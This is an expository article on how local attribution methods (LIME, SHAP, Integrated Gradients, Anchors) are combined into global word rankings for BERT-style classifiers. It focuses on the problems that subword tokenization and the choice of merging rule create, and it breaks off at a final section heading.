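# Combining local explanations of transformer models into global word rankings

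## How one prediction is explained, and what a global ranking adds

A text classifier assigns a document to one of a fixed set of classes, such as positive or negative for a review, or spam or not spam for an email. People who build, study or audit classifiers often want to know which words affect the classifier's choice. A *local explanation* of one prediction gives each part of the input text an *attribution score*, a number for how much that part contributed to the output. A *global ranking* lists words in order of their importance to the model over a whole dataset. Older classifiers already had a global ranking in their list of coefficients. BERT and similar neural classifiers have no such list, so analysts compute local explanations for many texts and combine them.

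### The linear case

The older design is the linear bag-of-words classifier. It ignores word order and computes

$$f(x) = b + \sum_j w_j x_j$$

where $x_j$ is 1 if word $j$ occurs in the text and 0 if it does not, $w_j$ is the coefficient that the model learned for that word in training, and $b$ is a constant. If "awful" has a coefficient of −2.1, it lowers the score by 2.1 in every review that contains it, whatever else the review says. Sorting the vocabulary by coefficient gives the global ranking. Listing the coefficients of the words in one review gives the local explanation, from the same numbers. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, note that practitioners regularly debug linear models this way, by looking at the products of coefficients and feature values.

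A model of this form is *additive*, meaning its output is a constant plus one fixed weight for each input part present. Additivity makes the ranking trustworthy as an exact description of the model. It does not settle what "important" means, since a word with a very large weight that appears in two texts out of ten thousand will top the list but affect almost no outputs.

### From text to score in BERT

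BERT is a neural network for language that Devlin, Chang and colleagues introduced in *BERT* (2018). Its vocabulary has about 30,000 *pieces*, each a whole word or a fragment of one. A piece enters the network as an embedding, a vector of 768 numbers in the smaller of the two original models. The embedding is the sum of three vectors, one each for the piece itself, its position, and the text segment it belongs to. Twelve layers then rework the embeddings. In each layer, a mechanism called self-attention mixes information from all the other positions, to the left and to the right, into the vector at each position.

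A classification token is placed before every text. Its vector after the last layer, $C$, serves as a summary of the whole input, and an output layer with weight matrix $W$ turns it into class probabilities, $\mathrm{softmax}(CW^T)$. To make a sentiment classifier, a developer adds $W$ and adjusts all of the model's 110 million parameters on labelled examples.

The last step is close to the linear classifier above, but its coefficients apply to the coordinates of $C$, none of which stands for a word. "Awful" affects the output only through twelve rounds of mixing with its neighbours. Its effect can therefore vary between sentences, and the word can take part in an *interaction*, an effect that several input parts have together and none has alone.

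Word pieces add another complication. BERT splits text using WordPiece, which *Fast WordPiece Tokenization* (Song, Salcianu and colleagues, 2020) describes. The tokenizer first splits the text into words at spaces and punctuation. Within each word, it takes the longest vocabulary entry that matches the beginning, then repeats this on the remainder until it reaches the end. It adds "##" to the front of every piece that does not start a word. "Johanson" may become "johan" and "##son". "Ailments", which is too rare to have its own entry, becomes "ai", "##lm" and "##ents". If no entry matches at some point, the whole word becomes a single token for unknown words.

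This procedure does not look for meaningful parts, because the vocabulary comes from corpus statistics. *Enhancing Clinical Concept Extraction with Contextual Embeddings* (2019) notes that BERT splits "appendicitis" into "app", "##end", "##icit" and "##is", which breaks up the medical suffix "-itis". The paper rightly adds that this segmentation is not necessarily bad for the model, but it is bad for someone reading an explanation. A piece without the "##" mark is also the same vocabulary entry as the free-standing word, so the "app" in "appendicitis" starts with the same piece embedding as "app" meaning a phone application.

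The problem doesn't affect most running text, because common words have their own vocabulary entries. *The Impact of Word Splitting on the Semantic Content* (2024) examines existing words that are split, and these are generally infrequent. But infrequent words include many of the technical terms that a specialist would hope to find in a ranking. RoBERTa, GPT-2 and T5 use different subword algorithms from BERT's, but they also split rare words.

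### Four local methods on one sentence

*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) uses the sentence "This movie is not bad" as a running example. Suppose that a sentiment classifier gives it a 0.9 probability of being positive, that deleting "This", "movie" or "is" changes nothing, and that deleting the other two words has the effects below. The numbers are illustrative.

| Kept from "not bad" | Probability of "positive" |
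|---|---|
| neither word | 0.5 |
| "not" only | 0.4 |
| "bad" only | 0.1 |
| both words | 0.9 |

Each word alone lowers the prediction, but together they raise it. No additive model can reproduce this table, so any method that assigns one number to each word can only approximate it.

**LIME** (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) comes from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?* It makes many copies of the text with random words deleted, runs the classifier on each copy, and fits a small linear model $g$ to the results by minimising

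$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

Here $z'$ records which words the copy $z$ keeps. The copy's weight $\pi_x(z) = \exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$ shrinks as the copy gets further from the original text $x$, and $\Omega$ limits how many words can have a non-zero weight. A word's fitted weight is its attribution score.

Suppose the fit uses all 32 possible copies of the five-word sentence, with no cap, and halves a copy's weight for each word deleted. It then gives "not" a score of 0.5, "bad" a score of 0.2, the other words zero, and a constant of 0.1. These add up to 0.8, while the classifier's output is 0.9, because a linear model can't match the classifier's outputs on every copy. A different rate of decay would give different scores, and choosing $\pi_x$ is a matter of judgement.

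**SHAP** (SHapley Additive exPlanations), from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. The players are the input parts and the payoff is the model's output. With $F$ for the set of all parts and $f(S)$ for the output when only the parts in $S$ are present, part $i$ gets

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\bigr]$$

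The fraction averages over every order in which the parts can be added one at a time, so the score of part $i$ is the average change in the output when that part is added. In half of the orders, "not" comes before "bad" and changes the output from 0.5 to 0.4. In the other half, it comes after "bad" and changes the output from 0.1 to 0.9. The score for "not" is the average of −0.1 and +0.8, which is 0.35. For "bad", the two changes are −0.4 and +0.5, so its score is 0.05. The scores sum to 0.40, which is the difference between the output for the full text (0.9) and the output for the empty text (0.5).

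Lundberg and Lee call this last property local accuracy. They prove that only Shapley values satisfy both it and two other conditions. The first is that absent parts score zero. The second is that a part's score never falls when the model changes so that the part contributes at least as much as before in every context. They also show that LIME's regression produces Shapley values if it uses a particular set of weights. These weights are infinite for the full text and the empty text, so the regression must match the model's output exactly on both.

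Exact computation needs the output for every subset of parts. In *More Than Words*, Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues (2021) say this is feasible up to around 30 parts, which already have more than a billion subsets, so in practice the software samples subsets. The method also needs a definition of an absent part. Lundberg and Lee define $f(S)$ as the model's expected output given the parts in $S$. Zafar and colleagues replace each absent part with the unknown-word token, which takes less computation but gives BERT texts unlike any that people write.

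**Integrated Gradients** needs access to the inside of the model. Sundararajan and his co-authors start from a baseline input $x'$, for text usually a set of all-zero embeddings, and move in a straight line to the real embeddings $x$. Along the way they accumulate the gradient, the rate at which the output responds to a small change in each coordinate. The score of piece $i$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = \sum_{d}\,(x_{id}-x'_{id})\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_{id}}\,d\alpha$$

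where $d$ runs over the coordinates of the embedding. The method itself yields one number per coordinate. Adding up a piece's 768 numbers is safe as bookkeeping, because of a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness: over the whole input, the numbers sum to $f(x)-f(x')$. Software replaces the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 steps, and a user can check the result by seeing whether the scores add up as they should.

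The Integrated Gradients scores for "not bad" can't be calculated from the table above, because the method's path runs through half-strength embeddings that correspond to no text. If the output along the path followed the simplest polynomial through the four values, the scores would be 0.35 and 0.05, the same as SHAP's, but a real network's output may not follow that polynomial. Sundararajan and colleagues show that the two methods can differ. For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with inputs 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients assigns all the credit to $x_1$, while the Shapley rule splits it evenly. They concede that preferring either answer is "somewhat subjective".

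Integrated gradients also requires a choice of baseline. Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025), in *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*, tried four on a RoBERTa model: zeros, the mask token, the padding token, and the mean of all embeddings. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that other researchers have found counterexamples to the original claims that the method is unique, and they give new sets of axioms under which it is unique.

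**Anchors** asks a different kind of question: which words are enough to hold the prediction in place? A set of words $A$ from the text $x$ is an anchor if

$$\Pr_{z\sim D}\bigl[f(z)=f(x)\,\big|\,A \text{ kept in } z\bigr] \ge \tau$$

where $D$ produces altered versions of the text and the threshold $\tau$ is 0.95 in the original paper. In those altered versions random words of the same part of speech replace the words outside $A$, with similar words more likely than dissimilar ones. For "This movie is not bad" the anchor is the pair "not" and "bad". The search lengthens a candidate rule one word at a time, so it arrives at a pair when no single word is enough.

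*Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations* (Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld, 2023) ranks single words with a one-word version of the method. A word's score is the probability that the prediction stays the same when that word is kept and a language model rewrites other words around it. This version can't identify pairs of words, which was the method's appeal. Its scores also have no sign and don't add up to a fixed total. A word can score high because it supports the prediction, or because the prediction would stay the same even if that word were replaced too.

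Ribeiro and colleagues object that a linear explanation of one prediction can mislead readers about others. Someone who sees a positive score for "not" in "not bad" may expect "not" to be a positive word, but in "not good" it is negative. The score was still accurate for "not bad". The objection applies more strongly to global rankings, because they are meant to generalize from such scores.

### Two stages from local scores to a ranking

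Turning attribution scores into a list of words takes two steps. The first combines the scores of a word's pieces into one score for each occurrence of the word in a text. The second combines the scores of all its occurrences across texts into one overall score for the word.

The first operation uses a *merging rule* to combine the scores of a word's pieces into one score. If "ai", "##lm" and "##ents" score 0.06, 0.05 and −0.02 in some text, this occurrence of "ailments" gets 0.09 if the rule is a sum, 0.03 if it is a mean and 0.06 if it is a maximum. LIME and Anchors don't need this step because they delete or replace whole words, so they never produce scores for pieces. With SHAP, an analyst can either sum the scores of the pieces afterwards or drop the whole word at once and score it directly. Zafar and colleagues describe both approaches, using sentences as the larger units. Integrated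 Gradients scores have to be merged afterwards, because the method works on the embeddings of pieces.

An online course chapter, *Bidirectional Encoder Representations from Transformers (BERT)*, shows a ranking made without this operation. Its author trained BERT to sort book blurbs into ten genres, computed SHAP scores for 1,000 blurbs, and counted for each genre how often each piece had the highest average score in a blurb. Most of the results look sensible, with "recipes" leading for cooking and "mystery" for mystery and suspense. But "ly" ranks eighth for biography and memoir, well ahead of "family" and "author", and "ing" is in the top 25 for biography, cooking and politics. In one blurb, "outrageously" is split into "outrageous" and "ly", which are scored separately. The ranking groups that "ly" with the "ly" from every other adverb the tokenizer split, so the total doesn't correspond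 to any actual word.

The *aggregation formula* governs the second operation. The common default, and the quantity that the SHAP software's standard bar chart plots, is the mean absolute score:

$$I(w) = \frac{1}{n_w}\sum_{k=1}^{n_w} |s_k(w)|$$

where $s_k(w)$ is the score of the $k$-th occurrence of word $w$ and $n_w$ is the number of occurrences. If "ailments" occurs three times with scores of 0.09, −0.05 and 0.01, its mean absolute score is 0.05. A plain mean would give about 0.017, because the positive and negative occurrences would partly cancel. Taking absolute values keeps a word like "not" from vanishing in this way, at the cost of hiding which class it favours. Researchers have proposed several alternatives, among them the square root of a sum and formulas that penalise words that serve many classes.

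The choice of denominator can change the ranking. Dividing by $n_w$ ignores how common a word is, while the bar chart, which analysts mostly use for tabular data, divides by the number of rows. Lundberg and Lee derive that, for a linear model with independent features, the SHAP score of feature $j$ is $w_j(x_j - E[x_j])$. For a word that occurs in a fraction $p$ of the texts, the mean absolute value of this score over all texts is $2p(1-p)|w_j|$. A word with a coefficient of 2 that appears in one text in a hundred then scores about 0.04, while a word with a coefficient of 0.5 that appears in half of them scores 0.25. The coefficients rank these two words in the opposite order. So even where an exact ranking exists, the average of perfectly accurate local scores can disagree with it, because the average also depends on how often each word occurs.

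The second operation can also be slow, since it needs a local explanation for every text. Mor and colleagues ran the public Anchors code over 10,000 documents, which took almost two days. Optimised code cut that to a little over an hour.

### What people want from a ranking

Much of the interest is in spurious cues, words that predict the class in the training data but not elsewhere. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It reached 94% accuracy on held-out posts, but LIME showed that it relied on words like "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. On a fresh collection of web pages about the two subjects, the same classifier got 57.3% right. A version trained after many such features were removed got 69.0%, though it had done worse on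 the original test set. A single explanation can expose a cue like "Posting", but only if someone happens to open the right text. A global ranking doesn't depend on that luck. For example, Mor and colleagues ranked words for a BERT model that detects spam among Amazon reviews of toys and games, and found "Christmas" among the ten that most pushed the model toward predicting spam.

Other users are more interested in the classes than in the classifier. Aghababaei and colleagues study markers from social psychology, such as agency, the orientation towards setting and reaching goals. For markers with little labelled data, they deliberately overfit a model and collect the words with the highest attribution scores to use in building dictionaries. In *Linguistic Features in German BERT*, Beyer and Frassinelli (2025) use SHAP values to examine which linguistic features influence a model that sorts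 German newspaper articles by topic.

Auditors check whether a model relies on features it should not use. The clearest case in this literature involves tabular data. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin computed anchors for a model that predicts reoffending, and the anchors included race and sex among their conditions. They concluded that the model would be unfair if courts used it for bail decisions. An auditor of a text classifier would similarly search a word ranking for names, dialect words or terms for social groups.

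All of these uses depend on *faithfulness*, the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model computes. It is easily confused with plausibility, the degree to which an explanation looks sensible to a reader. The list containing "Posting" looked absurd but accurately reflected the newsgroup classifier, which a more plausible list headed by "God" and "Bible" would not have done. Judging explanation methods by how reasonable their output seems therefore tends to favour methods that conceal this sort of fault. Sundararajan and colleagues note that some evaluations of image explanations reward a method for placing its scores inside a box that a person drew around the object, although the model may well be using the background. In their own text example, Integrated Gradients flagged "charles" as a trigger for classifying a question as yes/no, an association that no annotator would have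 marked as relevant.

Zafar and colleagues measured how accurately and quickly people labeled texts in which words or sentences were highlighted. This tests how useful the highlights are to readers, but highlights could help a person find the true label without reflecting the model at all.

Testing faithfulness directly requires knowing what the model does, and nobody knows that about BERT independently of the explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore used models simple enough to inspect. They trained sparse logistic regressions and decision trees that used at most ten words for any one review, then checked how many of those words LIME recovered. It recovered more than 90% on both datasets. A rival method that removed one word at a time did much worse on the trees, where changing a single word often has no effect. This is good evidence about LIME on small bag-of-words models, but it does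 not carry over to a network with 110 million parameters and no list of the words it uses.

For such networks, researchers mostly resort to the *deletion test*, in which they remove the highly scored words and measure how far the prediction changes. Sundararajan and colleagues were sceptical of this test because a text or image with parts missing is unlike anything in the training data, and the output may drop for that reason alone. They found that every empirical test they could think of failed to separate errors caused by the altered input, the model and the attribution method.

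## From subword scores to word scores

BERT has no per-word coefficients, so analysts who want word scores start from local explanations, many of which score subwords. The common rules for merging subword scores can rank the same words in opposite orders. Even summing, the best-justified rule, can give a word a different score from the one it gets when the explanation method treats it as a single unit.

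### Why BERT's parameters are not word weights

The embedding table is the only part of BERT with parameters that belong to particular pieces. It holds some 23 million numbers, 768 for each vocabulary entry. None of the 768 numbers has a meaning by itself, because shuffling the coordinates in the same way in every embedding and rearranging the weights of the later layers to match would leave the network's outputs unchanged. The length of a vector is also a poor guide to a piece's importance, since BERT rescales each summed embedding to a standard size before the first layer.

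The effect of a subword piece depends on its neighbours, as with "bad" in "not bad", so a single number per piece would not be enough. An attribution score avoids this problem only by describing one occurrence in one text.

Rare words add two more obstacles. "Ailments" has no row of its own in the embedding table, and the rows for its fragments also serve unrelated words. Truong, Otmakhova and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting subword tokenization*, studied how language models handle negative affixes such as the "un-" of "uninteresting" and the "-less" of "effortless". They found that T5's tokenizer also cuts "un" from "unidirectional", where the prefix is "uni-" and doesn't signal negation. When training adjusts the embedding of "un" to suit one of these words, it changes the input for the other.

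A word also has no single correct division into pieces. Truong and colleagues compared how eight models split the geological term "anticlinal". BERT, XLNet, ALBERT and T5 split it into "anti", "clin" and "al". RoBERTa, GPT-2 and GPT-4 split it into "antic", "l" and "inal", and Llama-2 into "ant", "ic", "l" and "inal". A score for "anti" in BERT therefore has no matching score in RoBERTa.

The number of pieces per word also depends on vocabulary size. In *Optimal Turkish Subword Strategies at Scale*, Altinok (2026) trained WordPiece tokenizers with vocabularies of 2,000 to 128,000 entries on Turkish, which builds long words by adding a chain of suffixes to a stem. Words averaged more than six pieces with the smallest vocabulary and fewer than 1.2 with the largest. The small vocabularies split "okudum" ("I read", past tense) into single letters, while the largest kept it whole.

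Small changes in spelling can also alter the split within one model. When Truong and colleagues rewrote words like "unintended" as "un-intended", the share of words in which the negative affix was a separate piece rose from 67% to 93% for GPT-4 and from 66% to 98% for Llama-2. Capital letters can have a similar effect, because a case-sensitive vocabulary treats "awful" and "AWFUL" as different strings and may split "AWFUL" into several pieces. RoBERTa and GPT-2 treat the space before a word as part of its first piece, so a word may split differently after an opening bracket than after a space. BERT's tokenizer removes spaces before it splits words, and the lower-case version of BERT ignores capitals, but a stray space or hyphen inside a word still changes the pieces.

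### Which pieces belong to which word

Before merging scores, a program has to work out which pieces form a word. BERT's tokenizer marks continuations with "##", which identifies most words but not all. It separates punctuation first, so "don't" becomes "don", an apostrophe and "t", with no marks to show that they belong together. RoBERTa's tokenizer marks the beginnings of words instead, and a program that relies on those marks alone will attach a full stop to the word before it. *Explaining News Bias Detection* (Ghosh, 2025) explains two classifiers that flag biased sentences in the news. It combines the tokenizer's marks with an alignment to the original text, then corrects for punctuation.

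What counts as a word depends partly on convention. Turkish puts an apostrophe between a proper name and its case ending, as in "Ankara'ya" ("to Ankara"). If an analyst treats the apostrophe as a word boundary, the ending "ya" will appear in the ranking as a separate word.

### Sum, mean and maximum

Ghosh adds up the SHAP values of a word's pieces to preserve the additive property of Shapley values. Each distinct word then gets two global scores: its mean absolute score and its mean signed score across all its occurrences.

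Others average the scores of a word's pieces. Zafar and colleagues did this when they prepared highlighted texts for their annotators, so that the annotators wouldn't have to interpret highlighted fragments such as "##lm". Yet in the same paper they score a sentence by summing its pieces, and they don't explain why they treat words differently. *(Psycho-)Linguistic Features Meet Transformer Models for Improved Explainable and Controllable Text Simplification* (Qiao, Li and colleagues, 2022) also averages over pieces. Its scores are attention weights, the proportions in which BERT's self-attention mixes information from different positions.

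Other papers give a split word the highest score among its pieces. *Explaining Classes through Word Attributions* (Rönnqvist, Myntti and colleagues, 2021) does this with Integrated Gradients scores from the multilingual model XLM-R, to extract keywords for types of web page such as how-to guides and discussion forums. *Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, 2026) also takes the maximum when comparing explanation methods with words that human annotators marked as important. This matches the paper's training data, in which every piece of a marked word inherits the mark.

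Suppose a text contains three words with these invented scores. Word A has three pieces, with scores of 0.30, 0.10 and 0.05. Word B is a single piece with a score of 0.40. Word C has two pieces, with scores of +0.5 and −0.4.

| Merging rule | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.10 | A, B, C |
| Mean | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.05 | B, A, C |
| Maximum | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.50 | C, B, A |
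| Sum of absolute values | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.90 | C, A, B |
| Mean of absolute values | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.45 | C, B, A |

Each of the three words comes first under at least one rule. The largest changes involve C and depend on whether the analyst takes absolute values before or after summing. C gets 0.10 and comes last if the analyst sums first, as the mean absolute score requires, but gets 0.90 and comes first if the analyst takes absolute values first. An analyst can end up with the second order without choosing it, because some ways of scoring pieces discard the sign at the start. For models that label the grammatical role of each word, Altinok takes the length of each piece's vector of Integrated Gradients scores and sums these lengths to get word scores. Lengths can't be negative, so opposing effects within a word can't cancel.

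The sum is correct for an additive model. If every piece adds a fixed amount to the output, removing a whole word changes the output by the sum of its pieces' scores. Removing C would change it by 0.10, however large the scores of its two pieces are. The sum also doesn't depend on how the tokenizer divides the word. A word that contributes 0.40 scores 0.40 whether it is one piece or four. Under the mean or the maximum, an even split into four would reduce its score to 0.10, so an "AWFUL" in four pieces would count for a quarter as much as a one-piece "awful" with the same effect on the prediction. With the mean or the maximum, the scores in a text also no longer add up to a known total.

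The mean makes more sense for attention weights because they are above zero even for a piece with no influence on the output, so a sum grows with every extra piece. But averaging can also skew results. Qiao and colleagues use their word weights to find words that a simplified text should avoid, and they flag a word as complex if its weight is below the sentence average. Complex words are often rare, and tokenizers tend to split rare words. A word split into four pieces gets a quarter of the weight it would get from a sum, which makes it more likely to fall below the threshold. Some words may therefore be flagged because of how the tokenizer split them.

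The maximum works well for finding keywords, where one strongly indicative piece may be enough. It is a poor measure of evidence against a class, because a word with pieces at −0.6 and +0.1 gets a score of 0.1. It also makes words with more pieces more likely to score high by chance. If piece scores were noise, spread evenly between 0 and 1, a one-piece word would score 0.5 on average and a four-piece word 0.8. A word's score therefore depends on its number of pieces, although Mihaila describes the word-level evaluation as invariant to differences in tokenization. The evaluation does compare all methods on the same unit, the word.

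Rönnqvist and colleagues divide each piece's score by the square root of the sum of squared scores in the document before taking the maximum, so splitting one word can even change the scores of others. For example, if two words in a text contribute 0.4 each and the other words contribute nothing, both score 0.71 when each is a single piece. If the tokenizer splits one of them into four pieces of 0.1, its score falls to 0.22 and the other word's score rises to 0.89.

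### Scoring whole words from the start

LIME and Anchors normally work on whole words, so they have no subword scores to merge. *BERT meets Shapley* (Kokalj, Škrlj and colleagues, 2021) introduces TransSHAP, a version of SHAP for BERT that also works on whole words.

TransSHAP first splits a text into words, some punctuation marks and emojis, and assigns a number to each distinct item. It passes the list of numbers to Kernel SHAP, which fits a weighted regression to the model's outputs on altered texts. TransSHAP runs BERT's tokenizer on each text only after Kernel SHAP has altered the list. The classifier still receives subword pieces, but all the pieces of a word are present or absent together, and the regression gives one score per word. Kokalj and colleagues demonstrated the method on a classifier of sentiment in tweets.

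This avoids evaluating texts that contain only parts of words, which SHAP has to do when the pieces are separate players. For example, if Zafar and colleagues' implementation drops "ai" from "ailments", the model receives the unknown-word token followed by "##lm" and "##ents". BERT's tokenizer never produces that sequence, because it replaces a word it can't split with a single unknown-word token. BERT's mask token would be more familiar to the model, since BERT's original training hid individual pieces behind it, but the later training on labelled texts normally doesn't include masked pieces.

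Broken words are also very common in the calculation. SHAP adds the parts of the text in every possible order, so another word in the same text as "ailments" is equally likely to be added before all three of its pieces, after one of them, after two, or after all three. "Ailments" is incomplete in two of these four cases, so half the weight in the other word's score comes from texts with a broken word. For a word of $k$ pieces, the share is $(k-1)/(k+1)$. The scores of the pieces themselves are affected more, because each is an average of differences between two texts, with and without the piece, and at least one text in every such pair contains a broken word.

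Mihaila objects that masking or replacing whole words also produces texts without a coherent meaning. Kokalj and colleagues note that TransSHAP may produce ungrammatical or unintelligible sentences because it samples at random from the word space. They propose using a language model to choose better replacements.

TransSHAP was evaluated with a survey in which 38 people judged three displays of an explanation of the same example. LIME's display came first in the overall ranking with 54% of the votes, and TransSHAP's came second with 40%. The survey did not test whether whole-word scores describe the classifier better than merged piece scores do.

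The closest evidence comes from Zafar and colleagues, who compared the two approaches for sentences. They removed sentences in order of importance and recorded what share of the text they had to remove before the prediction changed. A smaller share means that the influential sentences were ranked higher. For BERT on film reviews, the share was 61% when SHAP treated each sentence as one player and 68% when they summed the scores of each sentence's pieces. Treating sentences as players did better in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, by 4 to 17 percentage points.

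Part of that advantage probably comes from sampling. The software used a little over 2,000 samples per text. The 10 sentences of an average film review in the dataset have only 1,024 subsets, while its 232 words have more than 10^69. Results from repeated runs are consistent with this explanation. When Zafar and colleagues ran SHAP ten times on the same text, the top sentences were more consistent than the top pieces in all 12 cases if sentences were players, but in only three if sentence scores were sums of piece scores. Grouping pieces into words reduces the number of players much less than grouping them into sentences, so the gain for words may well be smaller.

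### Why the sum differs from the score of a single player

The two approaches measure different things, so their scores can differ even without sampling error. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 when two pieces of a rare word and the word "not" are all present, and 0 otherwise. In whatever order SHAP adds the three parts, only the last one changes the output. Each part is last in a third of the orders, so each gets a score of 1/3, and the rare word's two pieces sum to 2/3. If SHAP treats the rare word as a single player, each of the two players is last in half of the orders, so the rare word gets 1/2.

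The score of "not" also changes, from 1/3 to 1/2. Splitting the rare word gives it a 2/3 chance of arriving last, which raises its score and lowers the score of "not".

The same reasoning works for an interaction among any number of parts. Let the output be 1 only when $t$ parts are all present, and let $k$ of them be pieces of one word. The pieces sum to $k/t$. If the word becomes one player and the other parts stay as they are, $t-k+1$ players remain, and the word gets $1/(t-k+1)$. The difference is

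$$\frac{k}{t}-\frac{1}{t-k+1}=\frac{(k-1)(t-k)}{t\,(t-k+1)}$$

This difference is zero when $k=1$, where the interaction involves only one piece of the word, and when $k=t$, where the interaction lies entirely inside the word. It is positive for values of $k$ in between. For example, if all four pieces of a word interact with "not", the word gets 0.8 of the interaction's value when its pieces' scores are summed and 0.5 when it is treated as a single player.

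The result extends to any classifier, because any function of which parts are present is a weighted sum of all-or-nothing functions like this one. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) lists additivity among the conditions that define Shapley values. Additivity means that a player's score for the sum of two functions equals the sum of the player's scores for each. The overall gap between the two word scores is therefore the weighted sum of the gaps for the individual interactions. Some weights may be negative, so gaps can cancel, and an additive model has no gaps.

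The two scores therefore agree as long as the word's effect doesn't depend on the rest of the text, even though BERT may need all three pieces to recognise "ailments". They can differ when several pieces interact jointly with something outside the word. This is common in language, for example when "not" or "hardly" comes before a rare adjective that the tokenizer has split.

Research on Shapley values for groups of features reached the same conclusion outside language processing. *groupShapley* (2021) calls the sum of the individual scores "post-grouped Shapley" and points out that it is not, in general, the Shapley value of the group. The small examples used to check this can hide the difference. *Beyond Single-Feature Importance with ICECREAM* (2023) warns that merging variables into a "super-variable" can change every variable's score, but merging and summing give the same result in its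 worked example.

*Group Vitality Indices* (2026) credits Marichal and colleagues (2007) with a definition in which one group becomes a player and everyone else stays separate, as in the formula above. In *groupShapley*, every group becomes a player at once, and TransSHAP does the same with words. Suppose two words have two pieces each and the output requires all four pieces. Summing the piece scores gives each word 1/2. Merging only one of the words gives that word 1/3, and merging both gives each 1/2 again. Merging every word makes sense for a word ranking, because a word's score then depends on how many words take part in the interaction and not on how the tokenizer splits them.

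None of these scores measures how much the output changes when the word is removed. In the first example, removing the rare word lowers the output from 1 to 0, but the word's score is 2/3 or 1/2. *Sequential Elimination and Union Shapley Value for Group Assessment in Coalitional Games* (2025) proposes a third way to value a group, based on removing its members. In its example, players A and B produce one unit of a good together, while C helps to produce a second unit. Summing and merging each give the pair A and B the same value as the pair A and C, although removing A and B destroys one unit and removing A and C destroys both.

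The usual justification for summing subword scores is therefore weaker than it sounds. Ghosh's additive property ensures that the summed word scores in a text add up to the right total, but scores computed with whole words as players add up to the same total, so the property doesn't favor either method. Zafar and colleagues also appeal to the common assumption that features are independent, but that assumption concerns how features vary together in the data. The two methods give different scores because of interactions inside the model, which can occur without any statistical dependence between the parts, as in the example with "not".

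Integrated Gradients, by contrast, moves all the embeddings from the baseline to their real values together, so treating two pieces as one variable changes neither the path nor the result. The word's score is by definition the sum of its pieces' scores. But the number of pieces can still matter. If a network's output were the product of three input strengths, each rising from 0 to 1, each input would score 1/3, and a word made of two of them would score 2/3. If the vocabulary had a single entry for that word and the output were the product of two strengths, the word would score 1/2. An analyst can score whole words directly with SHAP, but with Integrated Gradients the only way to remove this effect is to change the tokenizer.

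### When the score of a piece is informative

Merging also loses information. Word C in the table, with subword scores of +0.5 and −0.4, could be a positive root with a prefix that reverses it. A reader who sees only the total of 0.10 will conclude that the word hardly matters and miss the classifier's strong response to the prefix.

Truong and colleagues found signs of this in Flan-T5, a language model with 11 billion parameters. They asked it whether single words were positive, negative or neutral and computed Integrated Gradients scores for the pieces of each word. In the examples they show, negative affixes that turn a positive or neutral root into a negative word have high scores. In another test, on film reviews, they replaced words like "uninteresting" with phrases like "not interesting", and the three models they tested became slightly less accurate. They took this as a sign that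 the affix is a stronger cue to sentiment than a separate "not".

The pattern did not appear in another task, where the affix should matter most. When Flan-T5 was asked whether a word contained a negation, there was no clear pattern in the scores.

Their other results suggest that models recognise negated words without relying on a separate piece for the affix. A BERT model they trained for the task classified 94% of the negated words correctly, although BERT's tokenizer isolates the affix in only 52% of cases. In the remaining words, an analyst could not interpret any piece's score as the score of the affix. Some wrong splits are also misleading. A common one cuts "ill" from "illogical", where the prefix is "il-". In a ranking of pieces for a sentiment classifier, this "ill" would look like the adjective.

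Models can still misinterpret an affix that tokenization leaves intact. Truong and colleagues attached affixes to invented words, as in "dis-roagly", and asked models whether the result contained a negation. GPT-4 was right about every word with an ordinary affix but only 43% of those with a negative one. Most of the errors involved affixes such as "a-" and "re-", whose meaning depends on the word they belong to. Such an affix influences the output in combination with the root, so separate scores for the affix and the root can only divide a joint effect between them.

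The Turkish evidence supports piece scores more strongly, but under special conditions. Altinok used a morphological analyser to split words into stems and suffixes, so that every piece was a unit of meaning or grammar. Negation suffixes scored high in a sentiment example, case endings helped mark the boundaries of names, and number and tense endings scored higher than stems in part-of-speech tagging. The models were older recurrent networks, not BERT, and the heatmaps cover individual sentences.

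Altinok applied LIME to subword pieces instead of words. With WordPiece and BERT-style models, the explanations depended on the size of the vocabulary. One test sentence contains the ungrammatical form "kullanmabilen". With a vocabulary of 2,000, the tokenizer split it into "kullan", "##ma", "##bil" and "##en", and LIME spread its weight over all four. With a vocabulary of 32,000, the pieces were "kullanma" and "##bilen", and the weight was more concentrated. The second explanation is easier to read, but it has no separate score for the suffix "-ma".

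Altinok also measured how well WordPiece boundaries match the real boundaries between stems and suffixes, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The average was 0.74 for common nouns and 0.60 for heavily inflected words. So an analyst can't assume that the score of a WordPiece fragment is the score of a suffix, even in a language where suffixes carry so much of the grammar.

An analyst can keep both word and subword scores by ranking whole words and listing the scores of the pieces under each one. Word C would stay near the bottom of the ranking, but a reader could see the two large scores that nearly cancel. This is safer than ranking the pieces themselves, because the "ill" of "illogical" isn't grouped with the adjective "ill".

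## What has been proved about additive scores and their averages

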